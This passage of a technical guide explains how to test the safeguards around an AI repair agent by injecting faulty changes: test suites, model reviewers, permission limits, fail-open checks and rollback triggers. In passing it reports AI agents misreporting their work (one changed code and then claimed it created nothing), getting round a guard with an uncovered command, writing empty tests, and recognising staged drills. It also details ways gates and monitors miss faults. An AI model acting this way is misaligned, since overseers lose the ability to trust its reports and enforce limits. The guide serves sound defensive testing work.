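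Data left over from one run can also distort the next. In the food-ordering system, an order from one round of tests survived into the following round and caused failures that looked like effects of the injected fault. The researchers noticed only because they ran the tests twice with no fault and got different results. They then started every round with a fresh copy of the system.

The third check is that the people who wrote the faults haven't seen the gate. Someone who knows that the trigger fires at 1% errors will tend to write faults that cause 5%. Zhang, Wang and Lei concede a version of this problem. They wrote each group of tests to check one part of the system, so the group was almost certain to fail when they broke that part. Gates miss faulty changes more often when the writer hasn't seen the gate, so tests that use the testers' own faults are likely to overstate how many the gate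 catches.

There is also a case for writing faults with knowledge of the gate, so that they target its gaps. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) showed a language model the existing tests before asking it for mutants, and the model found weaknesses in those tests far more often than one that hadn't seen them. A team can use blind faults to estimate a catch rate and faults aimed at the gate to find holes to fix, keeping the two sets of results separate.

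Finally, the drill needs harmless changes as controls. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. A drill without controls couldn't have told these two reviewers apart. Overall, the reviewers in the study rejected correct designs 325 times and missed 59 bugs.

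A good control resembles the faults in size, style and the files it touches. The tester might pair the patch that cuts the payment timeout from 30 seconds to 3 with one that cuts it to 28. Some controls should look alarming but be correct, such as an urgent repair that doubles the number of database connections. Twenty controls are enough to expose a gate that rejects harmless changes fairly often. If it rejects 10% of them, it has an 88% chance of rejecting at least one of the twenty.

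### Finding the weakest fault a gate still catches

A gate that stops a total outage may still let through a fault that breaks one payment in 200. To find how severe a fault must be for the gate to catch it, the tester makes several versions of the same fault, each less severe than the last. For the checkout service, these could be patches that make 50%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% of requests fail.

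The tester starts with a severe version of a faulty change to confirm that the gate works, then tries weaker versions until the gate misses one. Some results near that point depend on chance, so the tester repeats each version several times and records how often the gate catches it. These rates are more useful than a single pass or fail because the team can state which severity the gate catches half the time and which it catches nearly always.

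The 0.5% patch should pass a rollback trigger set at 1% errors, because it raises the canary's error rate from the normal 0.1% to only 0.6%. Once the patch is on every server, it causes five extra failures a second, or 18,000 an hour. The trigger worked as designed, so the team has to decide whether it can accept that many failures.

The severity of a leak depends on its speed. Suppose a canary server can hold 500 spare database connections. A patch that leaks 50 a minute uses them up just as the ten-minute canary ends, while one that leaks 5 a minute takes 100 minutes. A trigger based only on errors will miss the slower leak, however often the tester repeats the drill. The team could catch it by adding a trigger on open connections or by lengthening the canary.

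The same fault can also be much easier to detect in one part of a system than in another. In AgentChaosBench, Zhang and colleagues added a delay of about 15 seconds to two kinds of step. When they delayed a call to a tool, which normally takes little time, the median increase was 15.0 seconds. When they delayed a request from one agent to another, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the time the second agent needed varied so much. A tester should therefore grade severity separately for each part of the system.

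A gate that catches a mild fault may miss a more severe one. For example, a server that crashes outright may stop reporting errors, and a trigger that counts reported errors would then read zero. The most severe version of a fault therefore belongs in the drill even if the gate has caught all the milder ones.

### SparseCraft's repair agent

Samartha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) included a repair agent in *SparseCraft*, but the system never used it. SparseCraft designs hardware for computations in which most of the numbers are zero. One AI agent proposes a change to the design, which must pass a series of gates. The gates check which files the agent edited and whether the design obeys fixed rules, then build and simulate the design, compare every output with the correct answer bit by bit, and translate the design into circuits. If a design fails, the repair agent receives the evidence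 and either fixes the design or reports that it can't act. Both agents run on Claude Opus 5.5.

In the main experiments, no proposal failed a gate, so the system never called the repair agent. Its perfect record contained no repairs. To test it, the researchers took designs that they knew to be good and added one defect to each:

| Injected defect | Faults | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't compile | 2 | 2 |
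| An output left unconnected | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong results | 3 | 3 |
| A design that hangs | 1 | 1 |
| A change that never reaches the hardware | 1 | 1 |
| An edit outside the permitted files | 1 | 1 |
| A schedule that overflows the memory | 1 | 1 |

The repair agent fixed all ten faulty changes at the first attempt, for a total of $1.98, in the sense that each repaired design passed every gate. That would be weak evidence if the gates were poor, but the researchers could compare nine of the repairs with the original hardware code, and seven matched it exactly.

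They also prepared two controls that the agent should not repair. In one, the proposed change needed more bookkeeping memory than the rules allowed, and the only way to make it pass was to undo it. The repair agent correctly declined. In the other, the change specified a larger array than the rules allowed, and the rule check rejected it before it reached the repair agent. The researchers excluded one further fault because it rested on a false assumption about their tools, the kind of error that the first two validity checks should catch.

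Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence that the agent stops when it should is weaker, since only one control reached the agent. The agent fixed every fault at the first attempt, so the drill didn't find the point at which it starts to fail. The natural next step would be to inject harder versions of the same faults.

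### Whether the agent recognizes a drill

Samartha and colleagues don't report whether their agent could tell an injected fault from a real one. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A repair agent that did so might take more care than usual, which would make the drill's results too good, or it might leave the incident alone because it judged it to be staged, which would make them too poor.

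In many drills, it doesn't matter whether the faulty change can be recognized as planted. If the tester swaps it in after the repair agent has finished, the agent never handles it, and a compiler or a fixed error threshold can't respond to hints that it was planted. Recognition becomes a problem when the agent has to diagnose a planted event, when a rejected change goes back to the agent for another attempt, or when the gate is itself a language model that reviews code.

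Cues in the text are the easiest to remove. Mahmud deleted file names and comments that hinted at the answer, and the AgentChaosBench team removed every marker of the injection and stored the labels separately. Faults written by a model need particular attention, because Meta prompted the model to mark each mutant with a comment at its start and end.

Other cues come from how the team runs the drill. A repair agent could notice that the change came from an unfamiliar account, that the affected customer is called Test User, or that incidents like this always happen on Tuesday mornings. The tester can submit changes in the agent's usual format and through its usual account, choose random times when staff are available, and mix a few faults into many real changes. If the agent keeps notes on past incidents, the tester should remove the drill from them afterwards, or the agent may recognize the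 next one. Replayed incidents have a similar weakness, because an agent that can search old reports may find the original incident and its fix.

To check whether cues remain, the tester can give a separate language model 20 drill cases and 20 real ones in random order and ask it to label each. If it guessed, it would get about 20 right, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time. A score that high suggests that the drills can still be told apart from real cases, and the model's explanations may show why. A low score is less conclusive, because the repair agent can read logs and files that the other model didn't have. The tester can also search the agent's recorded reasoning for remarks about a test, though an agent may suspect one without writing it down.

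When a drill is hidden from the agent, engineers may also mistake the faulty change for a real repair. The tester should keep a list of every injected change where the agent can't read it, and give the engineer in charge access to the list. The tester should also place a final block after the gate under test to stop any faulty change that the gate misses.

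## Testing the checks that stand before a change goes live

To test a pre-release check, the tester replaces the repair agent's proposal with an injected fault and follows the fault until something stops it. Pre-release checks are the safest to test because a fault that passes all of them must still get past the tester's own block to reach a customer.

### Running the drill

Suppose a tester injects a patch that speeds up the checkout service's payment page but also edits the tax service's configuration, which the repair agent isn't allowed to touch. The tester expects the check that limits which files the agent can edit to reject the patch.

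Before starting, the tester records the state of everything the patch could alter, such as the software version on each server, the configuration files and the main copy of the code. A hash of each file is enough, since this short fingerprint changes if any byte does. The tester also sets up the final block, for instance by configuring the release step to reject the patch's identifier, and tests the block on a harmless change first.

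The tester then lets the repair agent finish a normal run and swaps its patch for the faulty one, keeping the agent's usual format and account. The faulty patch should go through the live pipeline's checks. Many teams have a copy of the pipeline for trials, but the copy may have newer rules, different permissions, or a check that nobody ever switched on in the live pipeline. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), a study of AI agents that write mathematically verified software, describes a similar gap. One validation program rejected every faulty input Philipp tried, so a test of the program by itself would have given a perfect score. But no gate required the program to be run, and it ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.

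The main result is whether the fault reaches the final block. If it does, that counts as a miss, even if a check printed a rejection, because some checks are only advisory and don't stop the pipeline. If the fault doesn't reach the final block, the tester records which check stopped it, the stated reason, and which version of the rules was in force.

Finally, the tester takes the fingerprints again to confirm that nothing was applied. Philipp took them before and after every attack and found the installed programs, the main code and the protected specifications bit-for-bit identical. An agent's own report can't replace this check. In an earlier version of the experiment, an AI agent told to deceive the gates changed the code and then wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

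The checks can also leave changed data behind. A test suite that runs the faulty patch may write orders to a shared database before failing, so the comparison should cover everything the checks can write to.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

Suppose the pipeline rejects the tax patch because its description lacks a ticket number. The tester has learned nothing about the file limit, and the next patch that edits the tax configuration may have a ticket number and get through. If the team counts the first rejection as a pass, it will trust a file limit check that may never have run.

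Google's figures for FlowAgent, its agent for repairing failing tests, show how large this error could be. FlowAgent produced fixes for 421,818 code changes, and automatic filters dropped 126,310 of them, or 30%. Ziftci and colleagues explain that the filters dropped these fixes because the developer had already edited or submitted the change, so the 30% doesn't measure how many fixes were wrong. If someone had sent 20 injected faults through those filters, about six would have been dropped, all because they were out of date.

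A check that crashes on a faulty change has not detected the fault. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tests written by AI agents, credits a test suite with rejecting a wrong patch only if the run finishes and the failure is stable. A crashed run counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection but stays in the total, so a suite can't raise its score by crashing.

A drill can use the same approach:

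| What happened to the fault | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The expected check rejected it and identified the defect | Pass for that check |
| Another check rejected it and identified the defect | Pass for the pipeline, but the expected check is still untested |
| A check rejected it over something unrelated | No result: remove the unrelated problem and repeat |
| A check crashed and the pipeline held the change | No result for the check's judgment |
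| It reached the final block | Miss |

Sometimes the reason given for a rejection is too vague to classify, such as "payment test failed". The tester can then submit the same patch without the defect. If the pipeline rejects that patch with the same message, the defect didn't cause the original rejection.

### Test suites

The most familiar pre-release check is to run the software's tests on the patched code. This typically misses wrong patches whose mistakes no test exercises. How often it misses them depends heavily on whether the suite includes a test for the fault the patch should fix.

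SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, uses tests to check whether patches are correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11% of the patches that pass these tests are wrong. The researchers used a tool called PatchDiff to pick out suspicious patches, examined 30% of those by hand and confirmed 22 as wrong. The 11% estimate assumes that the unexamined suspicious patches are wrong at the same rate. Running every test the developers had written would have exposed only half of the 22.

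The results are much worse when the suite has no test for the fault. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, ran a Google repair agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs that people had reported. They removed the patches that didn't build or that broke existing tests, then ran a hidden test that reproduces the bug on the rest. On average, about 86% of the remaining patches failed it. For another 50 bugs, mostly memory errors and similar faults that automatic tools had found, a patch first had to pass a test that reproduced the bug. The researchers inspected the patches that passed and judged about half of them correct.

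FlowAgent's results fall between those on SWE-bench and the ones above. Three experienced developers judged its fixes for 195 failing tests and found 131 correct. The other third were wrong or not quite right, even though FlowAgent posts a fix only after the tests pass.

These figures don't measure the effect of the tests alone, because the bugs and the agents also differ. But existing tests mainly check that a patch hasn't broken the behavior they cover. Showing that the patch fixes the fault requires a test of that fault, which usually doesn't exist yet after a live incident. When a team uses a repair agent, its test suite is therefore likely to perform more like Google's existing tests than like SWE-bench's.

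An AI agent can write the missing test, but the test may reject good repairs. Lu and colleagues had 12 agent set-ups write tests for 619 programming problems and ran the tests on 54,830 wrong patches and 27,749 correct ones. The set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests detected the original bug and judged every patch correctly in 9.2% of the problems.

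One problem concerned a setting in the Caddy web server that holds a list of network addresses. The AI-written test rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the list was empty, which nobody had asked for. It also accepted a wrong patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check.

Lu and colleagues left out problems whose bugs the AI agents could consistently reproduce, so results may be better on ordinary problems. They also counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, which are imperfect. Still, a check that rejects half of the good repairs would prolong many outages, yet it would rank best of the 12 in a drill without harmless controls.

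A tester can also measure how thoroughly a test suite checks a change. *SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a survey of AI agents for computer security, grades the verification of a security fix on five levels. At the lowest, the tester confirms that the program still runs. At the second, they repeat the original attack, and at the third, they test the program's other functions. The fourth adds a search for further vulnerabilities, and the fifth covers the whole class of flaw.

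The scale adapts well to ordinary bugs. If the checkout service charges some customers twice, the tester could inject a patch that runs but fixes nothing, one that stops the double charge but breaks refunds, and one that stops it for credit cards but not for gift cards. The first of these patches to pass the test suite shows where the suite's coverage ends.

### Overall pass rates and component scores

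A gate that checks only the overall pass rate can let through a fault that the test suite detects. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues broke seven components of the food-ordering agent, one at a time. For six of them, including the defense scan, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the pass rate on the component's own tests fell by 25 to 91 points. Breaking the seventh, which feeds many of the others, lowered the overall rate by 26 points.

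The overall pass rate moves so little because each component has few tests. The filter that rejects off-topic requests, for example, has 11 of the suite's 238 tests. When the researchers disabled it, four tests failed, which is 36% of the filter's tests but only 1.7% of the total. A gate that required an overall pass rate of 95% would have accepted the change. Zhang and colleagues instead block any change that lowers any component's score.

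They also give a component without tests no score, whereas many systems would score it 100%. Four of the 23 groups of tests were empty, and one of these was meant to cover a part of the agent that had already failed in live use. A fix for unconfirmed orders had overcorrected, and for a time the agent failed to place about half of the orders customers had confirmed. The automatic score for live conversations barely changed, and people found the fault only through an exhaustive review.

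Component scores can't reveal faults in behavior that no test covers. When the researchers put two old faults back into the agent, no score changed. They acknowledge that their evidence that the scores locate a fault therefore comes from faults they chose themselves.

In a drill, the tester should break one component at a time and record whether the gate blocks the change. A drop in a dashboard metric doesn't count as a block, because the repair agent may submit a patch when nobody is watching the dashboard.

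### Replay of past cases

A replay check runs the changed system on recorded cases, including some that the system handled well before the change. It can catch a repair that fixes its target but breaks something else.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show that AI agents often propose such repairs. After failing at a task, an agent in their system could write a new rule for its own instructions. A gate outside the agent's control then replayed the failed task along with protected cases, which are tasks the agent had handled well on at least one measure. The gate kept the rule only if the result on the failed task improved and no score in any replayed case fell by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

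The gate rejected 383 rules on replay. Of these, 172 failed to improve their target. The other 211 fixed their target but damaged something that had worked, so a gate that checked only the target would have kept them.

These bad rules came from the agents' own attempts to improve, so they are evidence of how agents go wrong in practice, which injected faults can't provide. But they can't be used to calculate the gate's miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the rules it kept were harmful. Some of the 211 may also have been false alarms, because an agent's score varies from run to run. The researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

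A replay check usually misses damage outside the cases it replays. This gate used at most two protected cases per round and did not choose them for their relevance to the new rule. If a rule spoils 5% of what the agent does, two random cases will expose it only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 59 cases.

Replay can also miss damage that builds up over several changes. In one set of runs, the agent began slightly ahead of an unmodified copy and ended slightly behind it, while the average number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate by itself. For the shop, the tester could inject five patches in a row that each add 100 milliseconds to a payment. If the replay check allows each change to add up to 150 milliseconds and compares each version only with the one before it, all five will pass and payments will take half a second longer.

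### Review by a second model

Some pipelines have a second language model review the patch. Cambronero and colleagues measured how often such a reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepts a patch that doesn't fix the bug. It accepted 64% of these patches when it read the bug report and the repair agent's full record of its work.

In another version, the model first wrote down what a correct fix should do, using only the bug report and the original code. It then judged each patch against that description and accepted 28% of the wrong patches. This reviewer read only the patch and the test results, not the agent's full record, so part of the improvement may come from keeping the agent's reasoning out of the review.

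Even with the better reviewer, only three in ten accepted patches were correct, because so few were correct to begin with. A stricter rule, which kept only the 10% of patches the model was most confident in, cut the share of wrong patches that were accepted to 4%. But it also lowered the share of attempts that produced an accepted, correct patch by seven percentage points, when only 11% of attempts were correct before any filtering.

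When a model reviewer accepts a wrong patch, the patch usually looks plausible, and a confident explanation may make this mistake more likely. The tester can measure the effect by submitting each injected fault twice, once alone and once with a false but convincing explanation in the repair agent's usual style. If the reviewer accepts 6 of 20 patches without explanations and 13 of the same 20 with them, the team should keep explanations out of the review.

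Reviewing a patch with a different model from the one that wrote it may also help. Philipp's agents nearly all ran on the same model, and he warns that keeping their reviews separate doesn't make their errors independent.

### Static rules and permission limits

A static rule, such as a list of protected files or a ban on certain commands, checks the text of a change without running it. Such rules often miss a forbidden change written in a form they don't cover. The operating system or cloud platform enforces permission limits on the account that the repair agent uses. These limits usually fail because the account has more access than the team believes, or because there is a second route to the same data.

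Philipp's red-team evaluation, in which he attacked his own gates, compared proven checkers with ordinary rules of this kind. In his system, AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, software that decides whether a logical problem has a solution. The checkers come with mathematical proofs that they accept only valid answers. Ordinary tools enforce the process around them, for instance by keeping agents from editing a specification that a person has approved. An AI agent compiled a catalogue of 61 defects in six classes, and Philipp put each one through the real gates:

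| Class of defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof of a solver's answer | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error in translation between two stages | 39 | 0 | – |
| Edit to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Proof step left out | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered code for reporting the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers accepted none of the 44 defects in the first two classes, while the tools that enforce the process accepted 14 of the other 17. The checkers' result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 36 of the 44 defects came from a test suite the team already had for one of the checkers. Some of those 36 were rejected as unreadable input, so they tested whether a program could read a file more than whether it could spot a wrong translation. The catalogue consisted of deliberate attacks, so 14 of 17 isn't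 an estimate of how often the process tools miss ordinary mistakes.

After the fixes, the process tools accepted none of the 17. Philipp points out that the re-run used the same catalogue the fixes were written for, so it shows that they stop these defects, not that they would stop new variants. After his first fix to the code that reports verdicts, an outside reviewer found two more variants that got past it, and both are in the table. A team can test for this by withholding some variants of each fault from whoever repairs the gate, then using them in the re-run.

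The re-run also needs harmless changes as controls. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for automatic repairs to the tests that score AI models during training: the known cheat must now fail, known good solutions must still pass, and every existing test must remain in place. The same conditions would suit a repaired gate.

Three of the six gaps that Philipp found came from rules that matched names or file types instead of what they were meant to protect. To look for such gaps, the tester can define a forbidden outcome, such as a changed tax rate, and ask several engineers who haven't read the rule to write patches that produce it. If the rule stops only some of the patches, it is matching their wording.

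To test a permission limit, the tester creates a decoy setting with the same protection as the tax configuration and tries to change it from the repair agent's real account. The tester's own account probably has different rights, so using it would make the result unreliable. The platform itself must refuse the change. If the agent declines to make it, the test reflects the agent's instructions, and its permissions remain untested.

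Agents can test these limits without any bad intent. During a legitimate clean-up in Philipp's experiment, a guard refused to let the coordinating agent delete a leftover piece of work. The agent then tried a different command that the guard didn't cover, and only a separate permission system stopped it. His guards also run under the same account as the agents, so an agent could in principle disable them. He leaves separating the accounts to future work.

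### Checks that test nothing

All seven of Philipp's empty tests got through. An empty test reports success whatever the patch does, for example because it is marked to be skipped or compares a file with itself. Whole checks can also be empty. One of his agents wrote a comparison with the wrong file names, so it compared no files and found no differences. Repair agents can create empty tests too, as FlowAgent did.

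A check can appear to run normally even when some of its tests never reach the behavior they are meant to test. In some of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the limit on replay length was set in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays ended before they reached that behavior.

To find out whether a check is empty, the tester injects a fault that the check would have to catch if it worked. For the shop's tests of payment totals, that could be a patch that makes every total zero. A single failure in a suite of 300 tests proves only that one of them works, so the tester takes each important test separately and breaks the one thing it covers.

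It also helps to count how many tests run. If the suite ran 300 tests last week and 212 today, someone should find out why 88 fewer ran before the gate accepts any change.

Finally, the tester submits a harmless change without the check's report to find out whether the pipeline requires the check. The pipeline should hold the change. Philipp's system now does this for his neglected validator. It accepts a change to a checker into the main copy of the code only if that exact version has a successful validation report.

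### Checks that let changes through when they crash

When a check breaks down, engineers say it fails closed if the pipeline holds the change and fails open if the pipeline releases the change.

Checks often fail open by accident. A pipeline may accept a change unless it sees a rejection message, which a crashed check never sends. It may also read the wrong result. Programs report success or failure with a number called the exit status, where zero means success, and a script that runs several programs in a chain can easily read the status of the wrong one. Philipp made this mistake while measuring his gates, and two rejected inputs looked like successes until he read the status directly. In a live pipeline, the same mistake would have released both.

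A weak fallback can have much the same effect. When Tayebati and colleagues' gate couldn't replay a case, it checked only whether the original failure became rarer over the agent's next three sessions, and didn't check the protected cases. Replay was never possible on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the gate rejected nothing in all four runs there. Over all 16 runs in the study, it rejected 46% of the proposed rules. The rules for Terminal-Bench may have been better than the rest, but a gate that never rejects anything needs to be tested with deliberately faulty rules before anyone relies on it.

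The tester disables the check and submits a harmless change, which the pipeline should hold. If the change goes through, a faulty one would have gone through too, so this drill doesn't need a faulty change.

The check can break in at least four ways: its process stops, it loses its network connection, it runs past its time limit, or it returns an answer that the pipeline can't read. Different code may handle each failure, so the tester should try them all. The tester should disable the check only for the drill's own change, or pause the repair agent, because a real repair could otherwise go live unchecked.

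A model reviewer can also fail open by judging a patch when evidence is missing. If Cambronero and colleagues' reviewer has no test results, it receives a note that no testing information is available and still returns a verdict. The tester can withhold the test results for 20 faulty patches and see whether the reviewer accepts more of them than it did with the results.

A check that fails closed can block an urgent repair, because the outage that needs repairing may also have taken down the check. If the reviewing model runs in the same data center as the checkout service, a power failure there stops both, and the pipeline then holds every repair. Someone has to be paged when the check goes down and be able to release an urgent repair by hand. The tester should leave the check disabled until the page arrives, note how long it took, and have the engineer on call release a harmless change.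 If no page comes, a real repair would wait in the queue while customers couldn't pay.

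## Testing automatic rollback on a live system

A faulty change that passes every pre-release check reaches 5% of customers, and the rollback trigger then has to stop it. To test the trigger, a tester must put a bad change on the canary and leave it there long enough for the trigger to react. This does some harm to real customers, so the tester first has to decide where to run the drill, how much traffic to expose, and how to end it if the trigger doesn't fire.

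### Staging or production

The first drill belongs in staging, a copy of the service that has no real customers, where finding a broken trigger costs nothing.

But tests in staging can miss faults that would appear in production. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Artificial requests can run through most of the code, but they don't reproduce the full caches and returning customers of a live service. Copying live requests to staging is more realistic, but the copies can disturb production if the two systems share anything. In the shop, a copied payment request could charge a customer twice.

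Some faults appear only in particular places. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft system that monitors software releases across the Azure cloud and stops the bad ones. One release passed the early test stages, then exposed a compatibility bug in a single region in the south of France.

Staging also has its own trigger, which, like a trial copy of the pipeline, may be set up differently from the live one.

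A production drill makes sense once the trigger has passed in staging and the remaining doubts are about live traffic, data or permissions. The team should be able to calculate the largest likely loss and accept it, and a rollback must be able to undo the damage. The patch that applies a coupon twice fails this last condition, because rolling back the code doesn't correct the orders the patch has already written.

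### The written plan

For the checkout service, the plan might look like this:

| Decision | Value |
|---|---|
| Faulty change | A patch that makes 10% of the canary's requests fail |
| Expected result | The trigger fires within 60 seconds, and the old version is back within another 60 |
| Traffic | 5%, during working hours |
| Expected cost | At most 600 failed requests |
| Abort condition | 120 seconds, or 700 failed requests, or an error rate above 0.3% on the other servers |
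| Stop control | A switch at the load balancer that sends the canary's traffic to unchanged servers |
| Miss | The tester's stop control has to end the drill because the trigger didn't |

If the tester doesn't write down the expected result beforehand, almost any rollback can pass for a success, even one that took eight minutes. The abort condition also has to leave the rollback trigger enough time to fire. If the tester stops the drill after 20 seconds, nobody can tell whether the trigger would have fired at 30 seconds.

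The stop control must work even if the rollback system doesn't. A tester who relies on the rollback button to stop the drill can't end the drill if the button is broken, which is one of the faults the drill is meant to detect.

Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform tests whether customers can still watch videos when part of the service fails. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how the platform simulates these failures without breaking any servers. The platform labels selected users' requests as they enter Netflix's systems, and the label makes a later call return an error or wait. The platform stops an experiment by withdrawing the instruction to add labels, so nobody has to redeploy anything.

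The shop's switch at the load balancer works similarly. The tester can add a second safeguard by writing an expiry time into the faulty patch, so that the patch behaves normally after three minutes even if the tester loses the connection. The tester needs to try both safeguards on a harmless change first.

The stop control also needs its own measurements. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is typically five minutes old, so for each experiment the platform starts a separate job that counts successful and failed video starts every second. In the shop, if the stop control used the same data feed as the trigger, a failure of that feed would disable both. The platform's own monitoring can also crash. Slides from QCon New York, a software conference, list this among the conditions under which the platform should "fail open", which here presumably means letting requests through without the fault.

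Netflix also limits how much harm the experiments can do. Together, the experiments running at any one time can affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions. They run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work, and never while engineers are moving traffic between regions, because that changes the request counts the platform relies on.

These limits don't always hold. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter by Netflix engineers in an O'Reilly book, reports that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures that reached more people, and the engineers had to make an emergency stop. The shop's plan therefore includes an abort condition for the servers outside the canary.

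### From injection to reversal

The tester now has to get the faulty patch past checks meant to reject it. The simplest way is to choose a fault the checks can't detect, such as the three-second payment timeout. Otherwise, the tester can give that patch an exemption that expires within the hour and leave the checks on for everything else. After the drill, the tester resubmits the patch without the exemption, and the checks should reject it.

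The patch should still go through the normal release step. If the tester copies it onto the servers by hand, the release system has no record of a change and therefore nothing to reverse.

The tester also writes down which version the rollback should restore. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance for teams that run AI agents, recommends returning to a version that the team has marked as known-good, because the most recent one may be only an hour old and unproven. The tester needs further checks to confirm that the rollback restored the earlier state.

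During the drill, the tester records when the first customer request reaches the faulty version, when the error rate crosses the limit, when the trigger fires, and when the faulty version serves its last request. Suppose the canary handles 3,000 requests a minute and the trigger fires when more than 1% of its requests over the past minute have failed. The limit is then 30 errors, and a patch that causes five failures a second reaches it in about six seconds.

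If the trigger fires after 45 seconds, collecting and processing the data took about 39 of them. Lowering the threshold would save at most six seconds, while a faster data feed could save much more. If restoring the old version then takes another 50 seconds, the drill lasts 95 seconds and about 475 requests fail.

If the trigger relied on data that was five minutes old, as in Netflix's ordinary monitoring, it couldn't fire for at least five minutes. In that time, a change that broke every canary request would cause 15,000 failures. AWS's target for the entire recovery is five minutes, so a team could meet it and still have 15,000 requests fail.

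Before counting the drill as a pass, the tester checks the logs to see what started the rollback, because an engineer who noticed the errors and reversed the patch by hand would produce the same graph.

### What the trigger can detect

The patch in the plan is easy to catch. A change that breaks every gift card payment is harder to catch when only one request in 2,000 is a gift card payment. It raises the canary's error rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, so the expected number of errors in ten minutes rises from 30 to 45.

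To detect a difference this small, a trigger can compare the canary with a control group, a set of servers that handle the same amount of traffic but run the old version. If errors occur independently, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which reverses one harmless change in twenty, fires when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard deviations:

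Standard deviation = √(30 + 45) ≈ 8.7 errors

Limit = 1.645 × 8.7 ≈ 14.2 errors

The expected difference is 15 errors, just above the limit, so the test catches the change only about 53% of the time. The next table compares this test with two fixed alarms, all measured over the full ten minutes:

| Canary error rate | Expected errors | Comparison with an equal control group | Alarm at 1% on the canary | Alarm at 1% on the whole service |
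|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 45 | Fires 53% of the time | Silent | Silent |
| 0.2% | 60 | Fires 93% of the time | Silent | Silent |
| 0.6% | 180 | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| 10% | 3,000 | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| 100% | 30,000 | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The whole-service alarm does badly because the canary handles only a small share of the requests. When 10% of the canary's requests fail, the error rate for the whole service rises only to about 0.6%. About 18% of the canary's requests would have to fail before the alarm went off. Google illustrates the same problem with a sample application that it set to fail 20% of requests. On a canary with 5% of the traffic, this adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, an increase engineers could easily mistake for noise. Google therefore recommends measuring the canary and the control group separately.

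The canary would have to run for about 29 minutes to have a 90% chance of catching the gift card fault. If the trigger used all the other servers as the control group, its chance of catching the fault in ten minutes would rise to about 80%. But the canary's servers have just restarted, so a difference in errors might come from their empty caches and not from the change. Netflix avoids this problem by starting two new groups of servers for each experiment, each typically serving 1% of users, and injecting the fault into only one.

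Counting gift card payments separately makes the fault much easier to detect. The canary should receive about 15 of them in ten minutes, and if all 15 fail, the problem is clear without a statistical test. Basiri and colleagues report a similar problem with rare devices. If one brand of television can't play anything, the total number of video starts barely changes. They considered including more users of rare devices in the experiments but were reluctant to expose those users to more risk.

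The trigger can also raise false alarms if it measures errors over too short a period, or miss real failures if the period is too long. With one-second periods, the canary handles only 50 requests per period, so a single ordinary error gives a rate of 2% and sets off the 1% alarm. This would happen about 30 times in a ten-minute canary. With a one-hour period, a canary that fails 5% of its requests for ten minutes still averages only 0.93% if its servers were healthy for the previous fifty minutes, so the alarm doesn't go off. Google recommends a period no longer than the canary itself.

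Comparing the canary with the same servers an hour earlier is risky because customer behavior changes during the day. Comparing it with a control group running at the same time avoids most of that problem. But if the canary overloads a database that both groups use, errors rise in both and the difference stays small. Google therefore recommends using a fixed limit as well as the comparison. The tester should inject one fault to test each check, such as a patch that fails 0.5% of requests on the canary alone for the comparison and, in staging, one that slows the shared database for the fixed limit.

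Retries can also hide a fault from the trigger. In the talk *A Sticky Situation*, Netflix engineer Tucker explains that in an ordinary canary, a failed request often succeeds on its second attempt because it goes to an unchanged server. Netflix's experiment platform keeps each user in the same group throughout, so retries meet the same fault. The platform typically shuts down a harmful experiment in two to three minutes, compared with about 20 for an ordinary canary. It is faster partly because it counts video starts every second, whereas ordinary canaries check indirect signals, such as processor load, once a minute.

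Because each user stays in one group, a customer who encounters the fault can't escape it by trying again. Tucker advises against the method for services that have little traffic or no monitoring of the outcome that matters to customers. At the time of her talk, Netflix didn't use it for sign-ups for that reason.

### Reducing the cost to customers

If a faulty patch makes every canary request fail for two minutes, 6,000 customer requests fail. The patch in the plan makes only one in ten fail, which reduces the total to 600. A patch that makes every canary request fail would also cause 600 failures if the canary received only 0.5% of traffic.

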